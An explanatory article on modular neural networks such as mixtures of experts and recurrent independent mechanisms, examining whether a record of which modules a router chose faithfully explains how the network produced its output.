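# Whether a neural network's record of chosen modules shows what produced its output

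## Networks that choose which of their parts to run

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to produce the right outputs. An ordinary network uses every parameter for every output, so the parameters that help complete a line of computer code are also used when the input is a recipe.

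The designers of a modular network divide some of its parameters among modules, which are parts that the network can run or skip. Another part, the router, scores the modules for each input, and the scores determine which ones the network uses. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) survey such designs in *Modular Deep Learning* and describe a third component, a function that combines the outputs of the modules that ran, often as a weighted average. They also point out that a person can fix the routing in advance, for instance by assigning one module to each language. Learned routing is more interesting to anyone who wants to understand a network, because nobody knows beforehand which modules the router will pick.

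Researchers built networks this way mainly to save computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, noted that when the whole model runs on every example, the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of the model's size, because larger models also need more examples. If only a few modules run on each input, engineers can add parameters while the computation per input stays about the same.

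Some specialization may arise in ordinary networks without being designed. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite analyses that found clusters of neurons with a modular pattern, but also work in which networks did not tend to reuse the same cluster for similar subtasks. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* that specialized groups of neurons do not seem to form in practice. Either way, an ordinary network always runs all of its parts, so there is no choice of parts to record.

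### Soft and hard selection

Suppose a network has four modules, A to D, and for some input the router gives them scores of 2.0, 0.1, 1.0 and −1.0. The network then usually applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Here the weights are about 0.64, 0.10, 0.23 and 0.03. If the network runs all four modules and adds up their outputs in those proportions, the selection is soft, meaning that every module has some weight, even D.

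Hard selection gives some modules a weight of exactly zero. The common method, top-k, keeps the k highest-scoring modules and applies the softmax only to their scores. With k = 2, modules A and C get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and B and D get zero.

The zeros matter because of the way the network computes the result. In a mixture of experts, the best-known modular design, the modules go by the name of experts, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the output of such a layer as

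y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts,

where h is the list of numbers that enters the layer, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the weight from the router. An expert with a weight of zero adds zero to the sum whatever its output would have been, so, as Shazeer and colleagues observed, the computer need not work that output out. With a weight of 0.03 the computer still has to run module D in order to add three per cent of its output.

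The literature uses "soft" and "hard" inconsistently. Pfeiffer and colleagues call the top-k mixtures in language models soft routing, presumably because the selected experts still carry graded weights. But a record of chosen modules depends on which experts get zero weight, so for that purpose top-k is a form of hard selection.

### A small routing record

Many inputs arrive as sequences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and each such step is a timestep. From one timestep to the next the network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates as it goes:

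hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The new hidden state hₜ depends on the previous one and on the current item xₜ. In a plain recurrent network, the hidden state is the only memory of earlier items in the sequence.

In a modular recurrent network the router can make a fresh choice at every timestep. The modules that it chooses form the active set for that timestep, and the stored list of active sets for a whole run is the routing record. Take an invented network with four modules, two of them active at a time, which reads a sentence of five words:

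| Timestep | Input | Active set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | A, C |
| 2 | meeting | A, B |
| 3 | starts | B, D |
| 4 | at | A, C |
| 5 | nine | B, C |

A record of which two of the four modules ran at each of five timesteps takes ten letters. Four modules make six possible pairs, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible records, and each fits in 13 bits.

Some modular networks produce no list of chosen modules because every module always runs. One example is ThalNet, a recurrent network that Hafner, Irpan and colleagues (2017) built in *Learning Hierarchical Information Flow with Recurrent Neural Modules*. At every timestep, all its modules send their results to a shared centre, and training determines which of those results each module reads back at the next timestep. This is a kind of routing, and the researchers drew diagrams of it from the learned weights.

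### From vowels to language models

Mixtures of experts date from 1991. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several very simple expert networks, together with a router they called a "gating network", to tell vowels apart. The data came from 75 speakers and covered four vowels, in two easily confused pairs.

Earlier systems had compared the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert had to cancel the error the others left, and many experts ended up involved in every case. Jacobs and colleagues changed the training objective so that each expert had to produce the entire answer alone. The experts then divided the work, with some learning to separate one pair of vowels and some the other. In all the runs, with four or eight experts available, at most three kept a weight noticeably different from zero. Selection was still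 soft, because the final answer was a weighted average over all the experts, but it came close to a choice among them.

Later work made the choice explicit. In 2016, Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which assemble a network from named modules for each question. The router in *Routing Networks* (2017) picks one block of the network, applies it, and picks the next, so one set of blocks yields many different networks. With N blocks and d rounds of picking, there are Nᵈ possible paths. For example, four blocks and five rounds give 1,024.

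Also in 2017, Shazeer and colleagues placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two recurrent layers of a language model. Some versions had thousands of experts, and in one series of models four were active per input. The router made a new choice at each position in the text. Because the experts sat outside the recurrent loop, they could process all the timesteps of a passage in one batch. The researchers suspected that a model with experts inside the loop might be more powerful, but its timesteps could not be batched this way, because the input to the experts at one timestep would depend on their output at the timestep before.

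*Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) put the modules inside the loop of a modified gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent design. Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (2019) is another recurrent design that chooses among modules at each timestep.

Current large language models use the mixture-of-experts layer but not the recurrent network. Most of them are transformers, which pass every token (a word or a piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a set of parallel experts replaces the feed-forward part in some or all of the layers. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes every token going through the same attention mechanism before a router activates k of the n experts. The router commonly chooses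 experts for each token separately, but it can also make one choice for a whole sequence or document. When it chooses by token, the token takes the place of the timestep, and each entry in the routing record must specify both the layer and the token.

These networks have become large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 61-layer model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each layer, the router chooses six of 384 experts for each token, and one shared expert runs for every token. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about three per cent. The proportions are similar in A.X K2, a model built under a South Korean government programme. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that eight of 256 experts are active at a time, plus one shared expert, and that the model uses 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters per token.

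### Why the record looks like an explanation

Nearly all of the numbers inside an ordinary network are nonzero, and it is not obvious which ones mattered for an output. With hard selection, each module is either in the active set or outside it, so a person can read the list of active modules without first deciding what counts as a large number.

The list also takes up little storage. For each token that DeepSeek-V4-Pro processes, a full record consists of 61 × 6 = 366 expert numbers, which take up a little over 400 bytes. Storing just one vector from each layer, with 7,168 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, would take about 870 kilobytes per token, some two thousand times as much. An operator could plausibly log every routing choice a deployed model makes, but keeping all of its internal activity would require far more storage.

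Another attraction of routing records is that each choice is itself a step in the computation that led to the output, whereas many explanations of a network's behaviour are constructed afterwards and may misdescribe what happened. But this advantage doesn't extend to every entry in a present-day record. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed formula called a hash function assigns experts based only on the token's identity. The same token gets the same experts in any sentence, so those entries add nothing to what a reader could work out from the text.

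This idea draws on an analogy with engineering. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a modular system as one in which each module has a single purpose and serves it consistently, and they say interpretability is one reason people design software and hardware this way. If learned modules behaved like subroutines, a routing record would be like a log of the subroutines a program had called.

Early results encouraged the comparison. Kirsch and colleagues reported that their modules "specialize in interpretable contexts". Their language model had 15 modules and ran one at each word, and they found modules that it used on numerals, at the beginning of a sentence, or on the word "the". Shazeer and colleagues likewise wrote that their experts tended to become highly specialized in syntax and meaning. These observations, illustrated with examples, show when a module ran but not what it did with its input.

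Researchers still disagree about how far experts specialize. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) remark in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that the design naturally suggests that each expert is a unit of specialization. Some of the studies they review found experts that were chosen more often for a particular subject area, such as mathematics or medicine, while others found that the router's choices depended mostly on the token being processed or on syntactic patterns.

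The table for the five-word sentence above contains only ten letters and their order, but a reader can easily infer more from it. Module D ran once, on "starts", the only verb, but that doesn't establish that D handles verbs. Nor can we conclude that B and C produced the output after "nine" just because they were the two modules active at that point. What can a reader establish from the letters about how the network arrived at its output?

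## What it would mean for a routing record to be faithful

Whether the ten letters explain the output depends on what one expects of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The idea that module D handles verbs is plausible because D ran only on "starts", but it is faithful only if D does handle verbs.

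Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a system that has an extra component that writes a justification for each prediction. Engineers train this component on justifications that people wrote, so it learns to produce convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text matches the computation behind the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

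Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion can't test whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of bad predictions, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model works. Similarly, an auditor could find it useful to know that outputs tend to be wrong when module D runs, whether or not D caused the errors.

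By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, a routing record needs such testing even though the network produces it as it works. They treat the "inherent interpretability" of a design as a claim that its proponents still have to prove, and they use attention as their example.

### The dispute over attention weights

In these text classifiers, a recurrent network processes a passage in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. An attention mechanism then uses a softmax to give each hidden state a weight, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted average. Researchers often shaded each word according to its weight and presented the shaded text as an explanation of why the network had, for example, classified a film review as negative.

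Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked whether attention weights agreed with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means an identical ranking, the average agreement with that measure was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey.

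Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the original weights made "waste" look responsible for the prediction, but different weights that emphasized "was" gave essentially the same prediction. When they shuffled the original weights at random, the prediction moved by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a classifier detected diabetes in hospital notes, probably because a few telltale words determined the result.

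Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the mismatch between the attention weights and other measures of importance, because it mixes information from all the words before the attention mechanism weighs them. The hidden state for "was" may contain a lot of information about "waste". In simpler networks that process each word separately, the weights agreed much better with the other measures.

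Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention parameters together with all its others, so replacing the attention weights by hand breaks the model under study. They also pointed out that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. On two of the news datasets, a network with equal weights for all words did almost as well as one with learned weights, so experiments on those datasets could not show whether attention explains a network's output. The same check would suit routing, because a record of chosen modules explains very little if the network performs as well with randomly chosen ones.

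For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. They succeeded, although the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights evidently held information about which words mattered that the alternatives lacked.

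Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they conceded that the alternative weights should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. A later paper, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments.

With hard selection, part of the case no longer depends on experiments. Jain and Wallace themselves thought it more promising, because the few inputs that a network selects are then "by construction responsible for model output". They are right about what the network leaves out, but an item with a positive weight may still make no difference to the output. Hard selection also doesn't undo the mixing. In the five-word example, the hidden state that modules B and C receive at the last timestep may already contain results from A and D.

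### Five claims in place of one

"The routing record is faithful" could mean any of the five claims in the table. Any one can be false while the other four are true, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

| Claim | Definition | A test that could refute it | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | At every timestep, the listed modules ran and the others did not. | Put a counter in each module and compare the counts with the record. | The software runs every module and multiplies the unchosen outputs by zero. |
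| Completeness | Everything that shaped the output is on the record. | Hold the input and the listed modules fixed, alter something unlisted, and see whether the output changes. | A shared layer that runs on every input does part of the work. |
| Causal relevance | The output would have differed without the listed module, or with another in its place. | Remove the module at that timestep, or force the router to pick another, and compare outputs. | A later module overwrites the result before anything uses it. |
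| Stable function | One description of what the module does holds every time the router chooses it. | Write the description from one set of inputs and use it to predict the module's behaviour on new ones. | Module D changes how the network treats verbs in some sentences and dates in others. |
| Reproducibility | Running the same input again gives the same record. | Repeat the run and compare the two records. | Random noise in the router's scores tips a near-tie the other way, though each record is accurate for its own run. |

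Completeness is the hardest of these to meet, because a modular network usually contains much besides its modules. Under a narrower standard, a record is complete with respect to the modules if no unlisted module shaped the output, though the record may still omit most of the network.

Anyone who tests causal relevance has to define what counts as a different output. Removing a module might lower the probability of the next word from 0.98 to 0.97 without changing the word. The two interventions in the table, removing a module (ablation) and overriding the router's choice (forced routing), can also give different results. If modules B and C have learned the same function, forcing the router from B to C changes nothing, while ablating B may change a lot.

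A module has a stable function, in the sense meant here, if a person can describe what it computes in a way that holds for new inputs. A module's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so mathematically it computes the same function every time. But if it has a million parameters, that function may have no such description, or only one too long to be useful.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. They object that researchers keep refuting methods with single counterexamples, which can always be found because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. Their proposal suits causal relevance and stable function, where the useful result is a proportion, such as the share of entries that matter to the output. But a record of execution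 need not simplify anything, because the list of modules that ran on a given input is short and exact, so even one wrong entry is an error.

### The argument for an audit trail

Set out in steps, the argument that a routing record can serve as an audit trail goes like this:

1. The choice of modules is part of the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output.
2. Modules that the router does not choose contribute nothing.
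3. Each module has a known job.
4. So the record shows how the output arose.

The execution requirement, that the record match the modules that ran, directly supports the premise that the choice of modules is part of the forward pass. Reproducibility gives the premise some indirect support, because an auditor can check an entry later only if running the input again selects the same modules.

Execution and completeness with respect to the modules both support the premise that unchosen modules contribute nothing, but this premise holds only within a single timestep. Module D is not in the active set for "nine", yet it ran two timesteps earlier, and its results may have reached the output through the hidden state. To rule D out, a reader needs the whole record and some knowledge of what the hidden state carried forward.

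The premise that each module has a known job is the weakest of the three, and it requires the module's function to be stable. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) found that modules may not do what their names suggest, even when people choose those names in advance. Learned experts have no names. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that no single concept captures an expert's behaviour, and it explains the routing to each expert by combining several features of the model's internal activity. That makes the router's choices easier to understand but does not show what the expert then does, and measures of specialization often do not show this either.

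Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument also requires completeness in the full sense, because other parts of the network may have shaped the output, and causal relevance, because a module with a known job may have run without affecting the output. Similarly, a door log can show who was in an office on the day a document changed, and personnel files can show each person's job, but neither establishes who changed the document.

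One option is to require less of the record. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) presents a design in which the network keeps a separate store of numbers for routing and writes to it explicitly during the forward pass. An auditor can trace where the information in that store came from. The design does not require experts to have jobs that a person could name. However, it accounts for only one pathway that influences routing and does not explain the output.

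### A network made only of chosen modules

Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a network for which much of the argument works. Their routing network repeats a short loop:

1. Set h, the current list of numbers, to the input x.
2. Give h to the router, along with any extra information m, such as a label for the task. The router returns a choice, a.
3. Store h, m and a.
4. If a is the signal to stop, return h as the output. Otherwise run module a on h, put the result in place of h, and go back to step 2.

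After t modules have run, the output is

y = fₜ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …),

where f₁ is the first module that the router chose and fₜ is the last. (The formula in the paper lists the functions in the opposite order, but the loop applies the first choice first.)

Suppose module A doubles a number, B adds 3 and C squares. With an input of 2, the router picks B, which gives 5, then A, which gives 10, and then stops. The stored entries are (2, B), (5, A) and (10, stop). Anyone who has the modules can start from 2, apply B and then A, and get 10 without using the router.

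If the software follows the algorithm, execution holds because the same variable, a, goes into the record and determines which module runs. Completeness holds with respect to the modules because only a chosen module changes h. The calculation for this input doesn't use module C, so the output would still be 10 if C were replaced with any other function. The stored values of h let a reader check each step separately, but they make the record much larger, and a reader who has the input and can rerun the modules doesn't need them.

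The design does not guarantee that a recorded module affected the output. If the input is −3 and the router again chooses B and then A, B outputs 0 and A doubles it to 0. Module A ran and is on the record, but the output would still have been 0 if the network had skipped A or used C instead.

The record also doesn't show what each module does. In the example this is obvious, because someone defined A as doubling. In a trained network, A is the label for a large set of learned numbers, and the label doesn't help a reader understand them.

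The record also doesn't show why the router chose a module. Rosenbaum and colleagues compared methods for training routers, and Q-learning was consistently among the best. A router trained this way learns to estimate the reward each choice will bring and normally picks the module with the highest estimate. An operator could store those estimates too, but they wouldn't show why the chosen module's estimate was high.

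In one set of image experiments, the router received only a task label and looked up its choice in a table. This choice is easy to explain, but every image in a task takes the same path, so the record doesn't help us understand why the network classified a particular image as it did. When a single router instead based its choices on the numbers the network was currently processing, the network did about as well as random guessing. Fixing the number of steps, or giving each layer its own router, let some versions learn, but their performance stayed about 30 per cent below that of the networks with labels. In these experiments, then, the routing that worked well produced the record with the least information about individual inputs.

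Even this network's record was incomplete, because the router chose among alternatives only for the last few layers. Every image first went through three convolutional layers, a standard type of layer for images, which do not appear in the list of choices. The x that enters the loop is therefore already the result of much computation on the pixels.

### Paths through a network that never routed

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) produces records that look just like routing records, but for networks without a router. The method runs the training images through a trained network, collects the outputs of several layers, and groups similar outputs at each layer into clusters. For a new image, it records the nearest cluster at each layer, which gives a path such as 2→5→1.

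These paths can be informative. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, with a red patch on most cats and a blue patch on most dogs. Of the 4,578 images that followed one path, 4,576 had a blue patch, which suggested that the network had learned the colours and not the animals. Its accuracy fell from 96.5 per cent to 54 per cent when the patch colours were random.

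One way to measure faithfulness is to train a second model to predict the network's output from the path alone. For a network that sorted photographs of celebrities into five hair types, the second model predicted 71 per cent of the outputs from the last layer's cluster and 81 per cent from the full path. With 15 clusters in the last layer instead of five, the figure rose to about 90 per cent.

However, the network ran all of its parameters on every image and never chose cluster 5 over cluster 6. The researchers set the number of clusters, and a different number would have given the same computation a different path. A claim about which modules ran therefore does not apply here. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlations, without the causal guarantees that more detailed methods offer.

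In Rosenbaum and colleagues' network, a reader needs the input and the modules as well as the routing choices to recompute the output. The choices B and A alone do not give 10. The 90 per cent for cluster paths therefore should not be compared with a perfect score for routing. A second model trained to predict outputs from routing records, without the inputs, might do worse than the cluster paths did. A record can be exactly right about which modules ran and still be a poor guide to the output.

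Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, built a substitute that does make choices. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from 2025, take a feed-forward layer of a language model and train a replacement to mimic its output:

f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) · (UₜVₜx), summed over all the transforms t.

Each transform multiplies the layer's input x by a pair of matrices, Uₜ and Vₜ, and a gate scales the result depending on how closely x matches a learned pattern eₜ. Training penalizes using many transforms at once, so for any input one can list the few that were active. This list resembles the set of active experts in a mixture of experts, but the original layer contains no such transforms and does not choose among them.

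Matching the original's outputs is not enough to make this list faithful. The Anthropic team found that an earlier kind of replacement, the transcoder, did addition with a lookup table that had separate entries for facts such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers geometrically and add them through simple transformations, so the lookup table probably gets the right answers by a different method. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and that assumption seems to fail here.

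Lindsey and colleagues therefore also compared how the replacement and the original respond to tiny changes in the input. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian of both, a table of how much a slight change in each input number changes each output number, and measured how similar the two tables were. On an 18-layer model, the mixtures of transforms matched the original considerably better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. The match was still imperfect, and the roles of some transforms remained unclear.

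An engineer could also permanently replace the original layer with the replacement. The list of active transforms would then accurately record which transforms ran, but in a new model whose outputs would sometimes differ from the original model's.

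## How modular recurrent networks choose modules at each timestep

The meaning of an entry such as "A, C" in a routing record depends on how the network chose those modules. Researchers have built networks that choose in two different ways. In the five-word example, a router might have scored all four modules for the word "at" and kept the best two, or each module might have used its own measure of how well the word suited it.

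### A controller that picks modules for each word

In the modular GRU that Kirsch and colleagues built, a router that they call a controller chooses the modules. At each word, the controller receives the previous hidden state and 32 numbers that represent the word. For each of K slots, it multiplies these inputs by a learned matrix and applies a softmax, which gives each of the M modules a probability. The trained network fills each slot with the most probable module.

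This controller treats each slot separately, unlike top-k selection. With three slots and 15 modules, it produces three lists of 15 probabilities, and its definition allows one module to fill two slots.

Because the controller reads the hidden state, the same word can get different modules in different sentences, such as "at" in "The meeting starts at nine" and in "Look at this". A reader therefore can't reconstruct the record from the individual words, although this is possible for the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that assign experts with a hash function.

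Such a controller is hard to train. Training normally adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, but a slight change to the controller usually leaves the chosen module the same and occasionally switches it to another. Trying every possible routing record isn't feasible either. Kirsch and colleagues trained on 35-word passages with one of 15 modules chosen at each word, so each passage has 15³⁵, or about 10⁴¹, possible records.

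They used a method called generalized expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the best choices and fitting the network to those guesses:

1. Assign each training passage a random list of module choices and store it.
2. For a batch of passages, sample ten more lists per passage, using the controller's current probabilities.
3. Score the ten new lists and the stored one, and store whichever scores best.
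4. Take 15 small training steps that improve the modules' predictions under the stored choices and make the controller more likely to pick those choices.
5. Return to step 2 with another batch.

The score in step 3 is

p(y | x, a) · p(a | x),

where x is the input, y is the correct output and a is the list of choices. The first factor is the probability that the network gives to the correct output when it uses those modules, and the second is the probability that the controller gives to the choices. Suppose, for a single word, that the stored choice is module 2. With module 2 the network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.10, and the controller picks module 2 with a probability of 0.5, so the score is 0.05. If module 4 has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.2, its score is 0.06 and it replaces module 2. If the controller's probability for module 4 were only 0.1, module 2 would stay,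 even though module 4 predicts the word three times as well.

The scoring uses the correct next word, which is available only during training. When the trained network is in use, the controller predicts from the preceding text which module would have scored well. The routing record lists these predictions, and the network doesn't compare the chosen modules with the alternatives.

### How well the choices worked

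Kirsch and colleagues compared their method with two others. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, also samples lists of choices, then makes them more or less probable depending on how well the network predicted the text. It doesn't store the best list. Noisy top-k, which Shazeer and colleagues had used, adds random noise to the router's scores before selecting the k highest.

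The test used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with 0.9 million words. The results are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 230 means that the network's prediction of the next word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 230 equally likely words.

| Method | 1 of 5 modules | 1 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximization | 236.8 | 229.7 | 236.3 | 246.5 |
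| REINFORCE | 240.5 | 240.8 | 267.6 | 274.1 |
| Noisy top-k (k = 4) | 338.3 | 422.6 | not reported | not reported |

For comparison, a network that used the same single module for every word had a perplexity of 247.4, and one with three fixed modules had 241.3. Choosing one module from 15 therefore lowered perplexity by about seven per cent compared with one fixed module, for the same computation per word apart from the controller. It also beat three fixed modules, which require three times as much computation. But choosing three modules from 15 gave a higher perplexity than using the same three every time.

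The comparison with the other training methods is less convincing. REINFORCE ran without the penalty that researchers usually add to make a router use more of its modules. Noisy top-k with 15 modules did far worse than a network with no choice of modules. Shazeer and colleagues had used it successfully in much larger models, which suggests that the failure was specific to this setting. The networks were tiny, with eight units per module, and the paper gives one figure per configuration without showing how much results vary between runs.

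### Certainty and variety

A list of chosen modules doesn't show how close each choice was. When the controller chooses module 4, the list has the same entry whether the controller gave module 4 a probability of 0.99 or gave it 0.51 and module 2 0.49.

Kirsch and colleagues measured this kind of uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when a probability distribution puts everything on one option and highest when all options are equally likely. They calculated it in two ways. For a single modular layer and a batch of B inputs,

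Hₐ = (1/B) Σ H[p(a | xₙ)]

H_b = H[(1/B) Σ p(a | xₙ)]

where both sums run over the inputs in the batch. Hₐ takes the entropy for each input and then averages, so it is low when the controller is certain about each input. H_b averages the probabilities first, so it is high when the batch as a whole uses many modules.

With two inputs and two modules, A and B, the controller can assign probability 1 to A for one input and to B for the other. Hₐ is then zero and H_b is log 2, or about 0.69. If it gives both modules equal probability for both inputs, both measures are about 0.69. If it assigns probability 1 to A for both inputs, both measures are zero. This failure is called collapse. A low Hₐ with a high H_b is desirable.

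The modular GRU reached that combination on the Penn Treebank, as did a simpler network that Kirsch and colleagues trained on points from two overlapping groups. The correct output was a rotation for points in one group and a stretching for points in the other. The network had two modules and used one per point. One module learned to rotate and the other to stretch, so Hₐ fell to zero and H_b settled near log 2.

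However, a controller's certainty doesn't mean its choice has a good basis. When Kirsch and colleagues applied their method to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose on the training images but not on new ones. They found that the controller relied on specific features of the training images. A more constrained controller reduced the problem considerably.

### Selection by attention to the input

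The network in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) has no separate controller to choose modules. Each module has its own hidden state, which helps determine whether the module runs. Goyal and colleagues describe the selection as a competition among the modules to read the input.

The network selects modules using attention. For module k, it multiplies the module's hidden state hₖ by a learned matrix to get a query qₖ, a list of d numbers. It multiplies the input by another learned matrix to get a key u, also a list of d numbers. The better the query matches the key, the more weight the module puts on the input. The network adds a null row, a row of zeros that contains no information, as an alternative to the input. A softmax divides each module's attention between the input and the null row.

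The key of the null row is also all zeros, so its score is zero whatever the query. With a single input row, the weight that module k puts on the null row is therefore

nₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(qₖ · u / √d)).

The k modules with the lowest nₖ form the active set. (The letter k has two uses here, as in the literature: it labels a module in the formula and gives the number of winners in "top-k".)

Suppose there are four modules, two of which can be active, and d is 4. The input's key is (1, 0, 2, 1) and module A's query is (2, 1, 0, 0.4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up gives 2.4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 1.2. With invented scores for the other modules, the result is:

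| Module | Score | Weight on null row | Weight on input | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.77 | yes |
| B | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | no |
| C | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | yes |
| D | −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | no |

The weights also determine how strongly each active module receives the input. Since the null row contributes nothing, A gets the input at 77 per cent strength and C at 57 per cent, a difference that the entry "A, C" omits.

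Now suppose D had a different hidden state and scored 0.8 for the same input. Its weight on the null row would be 0.31, and the active set would be A and D. Module C would drop out even though its own state and its match with the input hadn't changed. So C's absence from an entry shows only that two other modules had better matches, not that the input was irrelevant to C. Conversely, the network always activates two modules, even if all four put most of their attention on the null row.

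An input with several elements, such as the regions of an image, adds one exponential per element to the denominator. Goyal and colleagues also describe a version for images that selects modules separately at each position. A record for that version would have to include the position as well as the timestep.

### Copying digits across a gap

Goyal and colleagues tested the design on a copying task. The network reads ten random digits, then a run of blanks, then a signal to reproduce the digits. The blanks lasted 50 timesteps in training and 200 in the test.

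All the networks in the main comparison copied perfectly across the shorter gap. With 200 blanks, the network that selects modules still had an error of 0.00, whether two, three or four of its six modules were active. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design, had an error of 3.56 with the same total number of units, and Transformers had 0.54. These errors are measured in cross-entropy. If the researchers averaged it per digit using natural logarithms, guessing evenly among the nine possible digits would score about 2.2, and the LSTM would have scored worse than that because it put high probability on wrong digits.

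Selection may explain only part of this success. In versions with nine modules, the error across the longer gap was 0.00 with three, four or five active and 0.24 with all nine, which suggests that leaving some modules out helps. But a network with only one module, where no selection was possible, had an error of 0.2, already far below the LSTM's. Goyal and colleagues point out that even a single module differs from an LSTM because it can use attention to refer to its own state.

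A second task also gave mixed results. The networks were trained to classify pictures of handwritten digits measuring 14 × 14 pixels, which they read one pixel at a time. On 19 × 19 pictures, the network with four of six modules active classified 73.4 per cent correctly, compared with 56.2 per cent when all six were active. But with five active, accuracy was 43.1 per cent.

Goyal and colleagues also plotted which modules were active at each timestep of the copying task, and the pattern during the gap clearly differed from the pattern before and after it. The rule fixes the number of active modules, so different modules must have been active during the gap. A reader could probably find the start and end of the gap from such a record alone. Finding where the network stored the ten digits would be harder, because inactive modules keep their states unchanged and may have held the digits all along.

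### Two layers, and two speeds of learning

Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) stacked several layers of such modules in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each module divides its attention among the layer below at the current timestep, the layer above at the previous timestep, and the null row. As before, the modules in each layer with the least attention on the null row are active. Activating about half the modules in a layer typically worked well.

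An entry in the record is harder to interpret because selection doesn't distinguish attention to the layer below from attention to the layer above. A module that puts 0.7 of its attention on the layer below, 0.1 on the layer above and 0.2 on the null row ranks the same for selection as one with 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, though the first is responding mainly to the current input and the second mainly to what the higher layer had already computed. As Mittal and colleagues replaced more pixels in test images with random values, the modules relied more on the layer above.

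Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, kept the selection rule but changed the training. They updated the active modules frequently, using short stretches of experience, and the attention parameters less often, using stretches four times as long. Agents trained this way learned navigation tasks in a simulated grid world faster than agents whose parameters were all trained together. Reversing the two speeds did not work nearly as well. While such an agent is still learning, module C's parameters may have changed since C last appeared in the record.

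### What recent recurrent models select

In language models, "recurrent" now covers two different arrangements. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, distinguish recurrence over input steps, in which a model carries a state from one token to the next, from recurrence over depth, in which it passes a token through the same layers several times. They argue that looping over depth alone doesn't let a model keep updating a state indefinitely, because each update that depends on the last has to happen higher in the stack of layers. Successive entries in a routing record may therefore describe successive tokens in one model and repeated passes over the same token in another.

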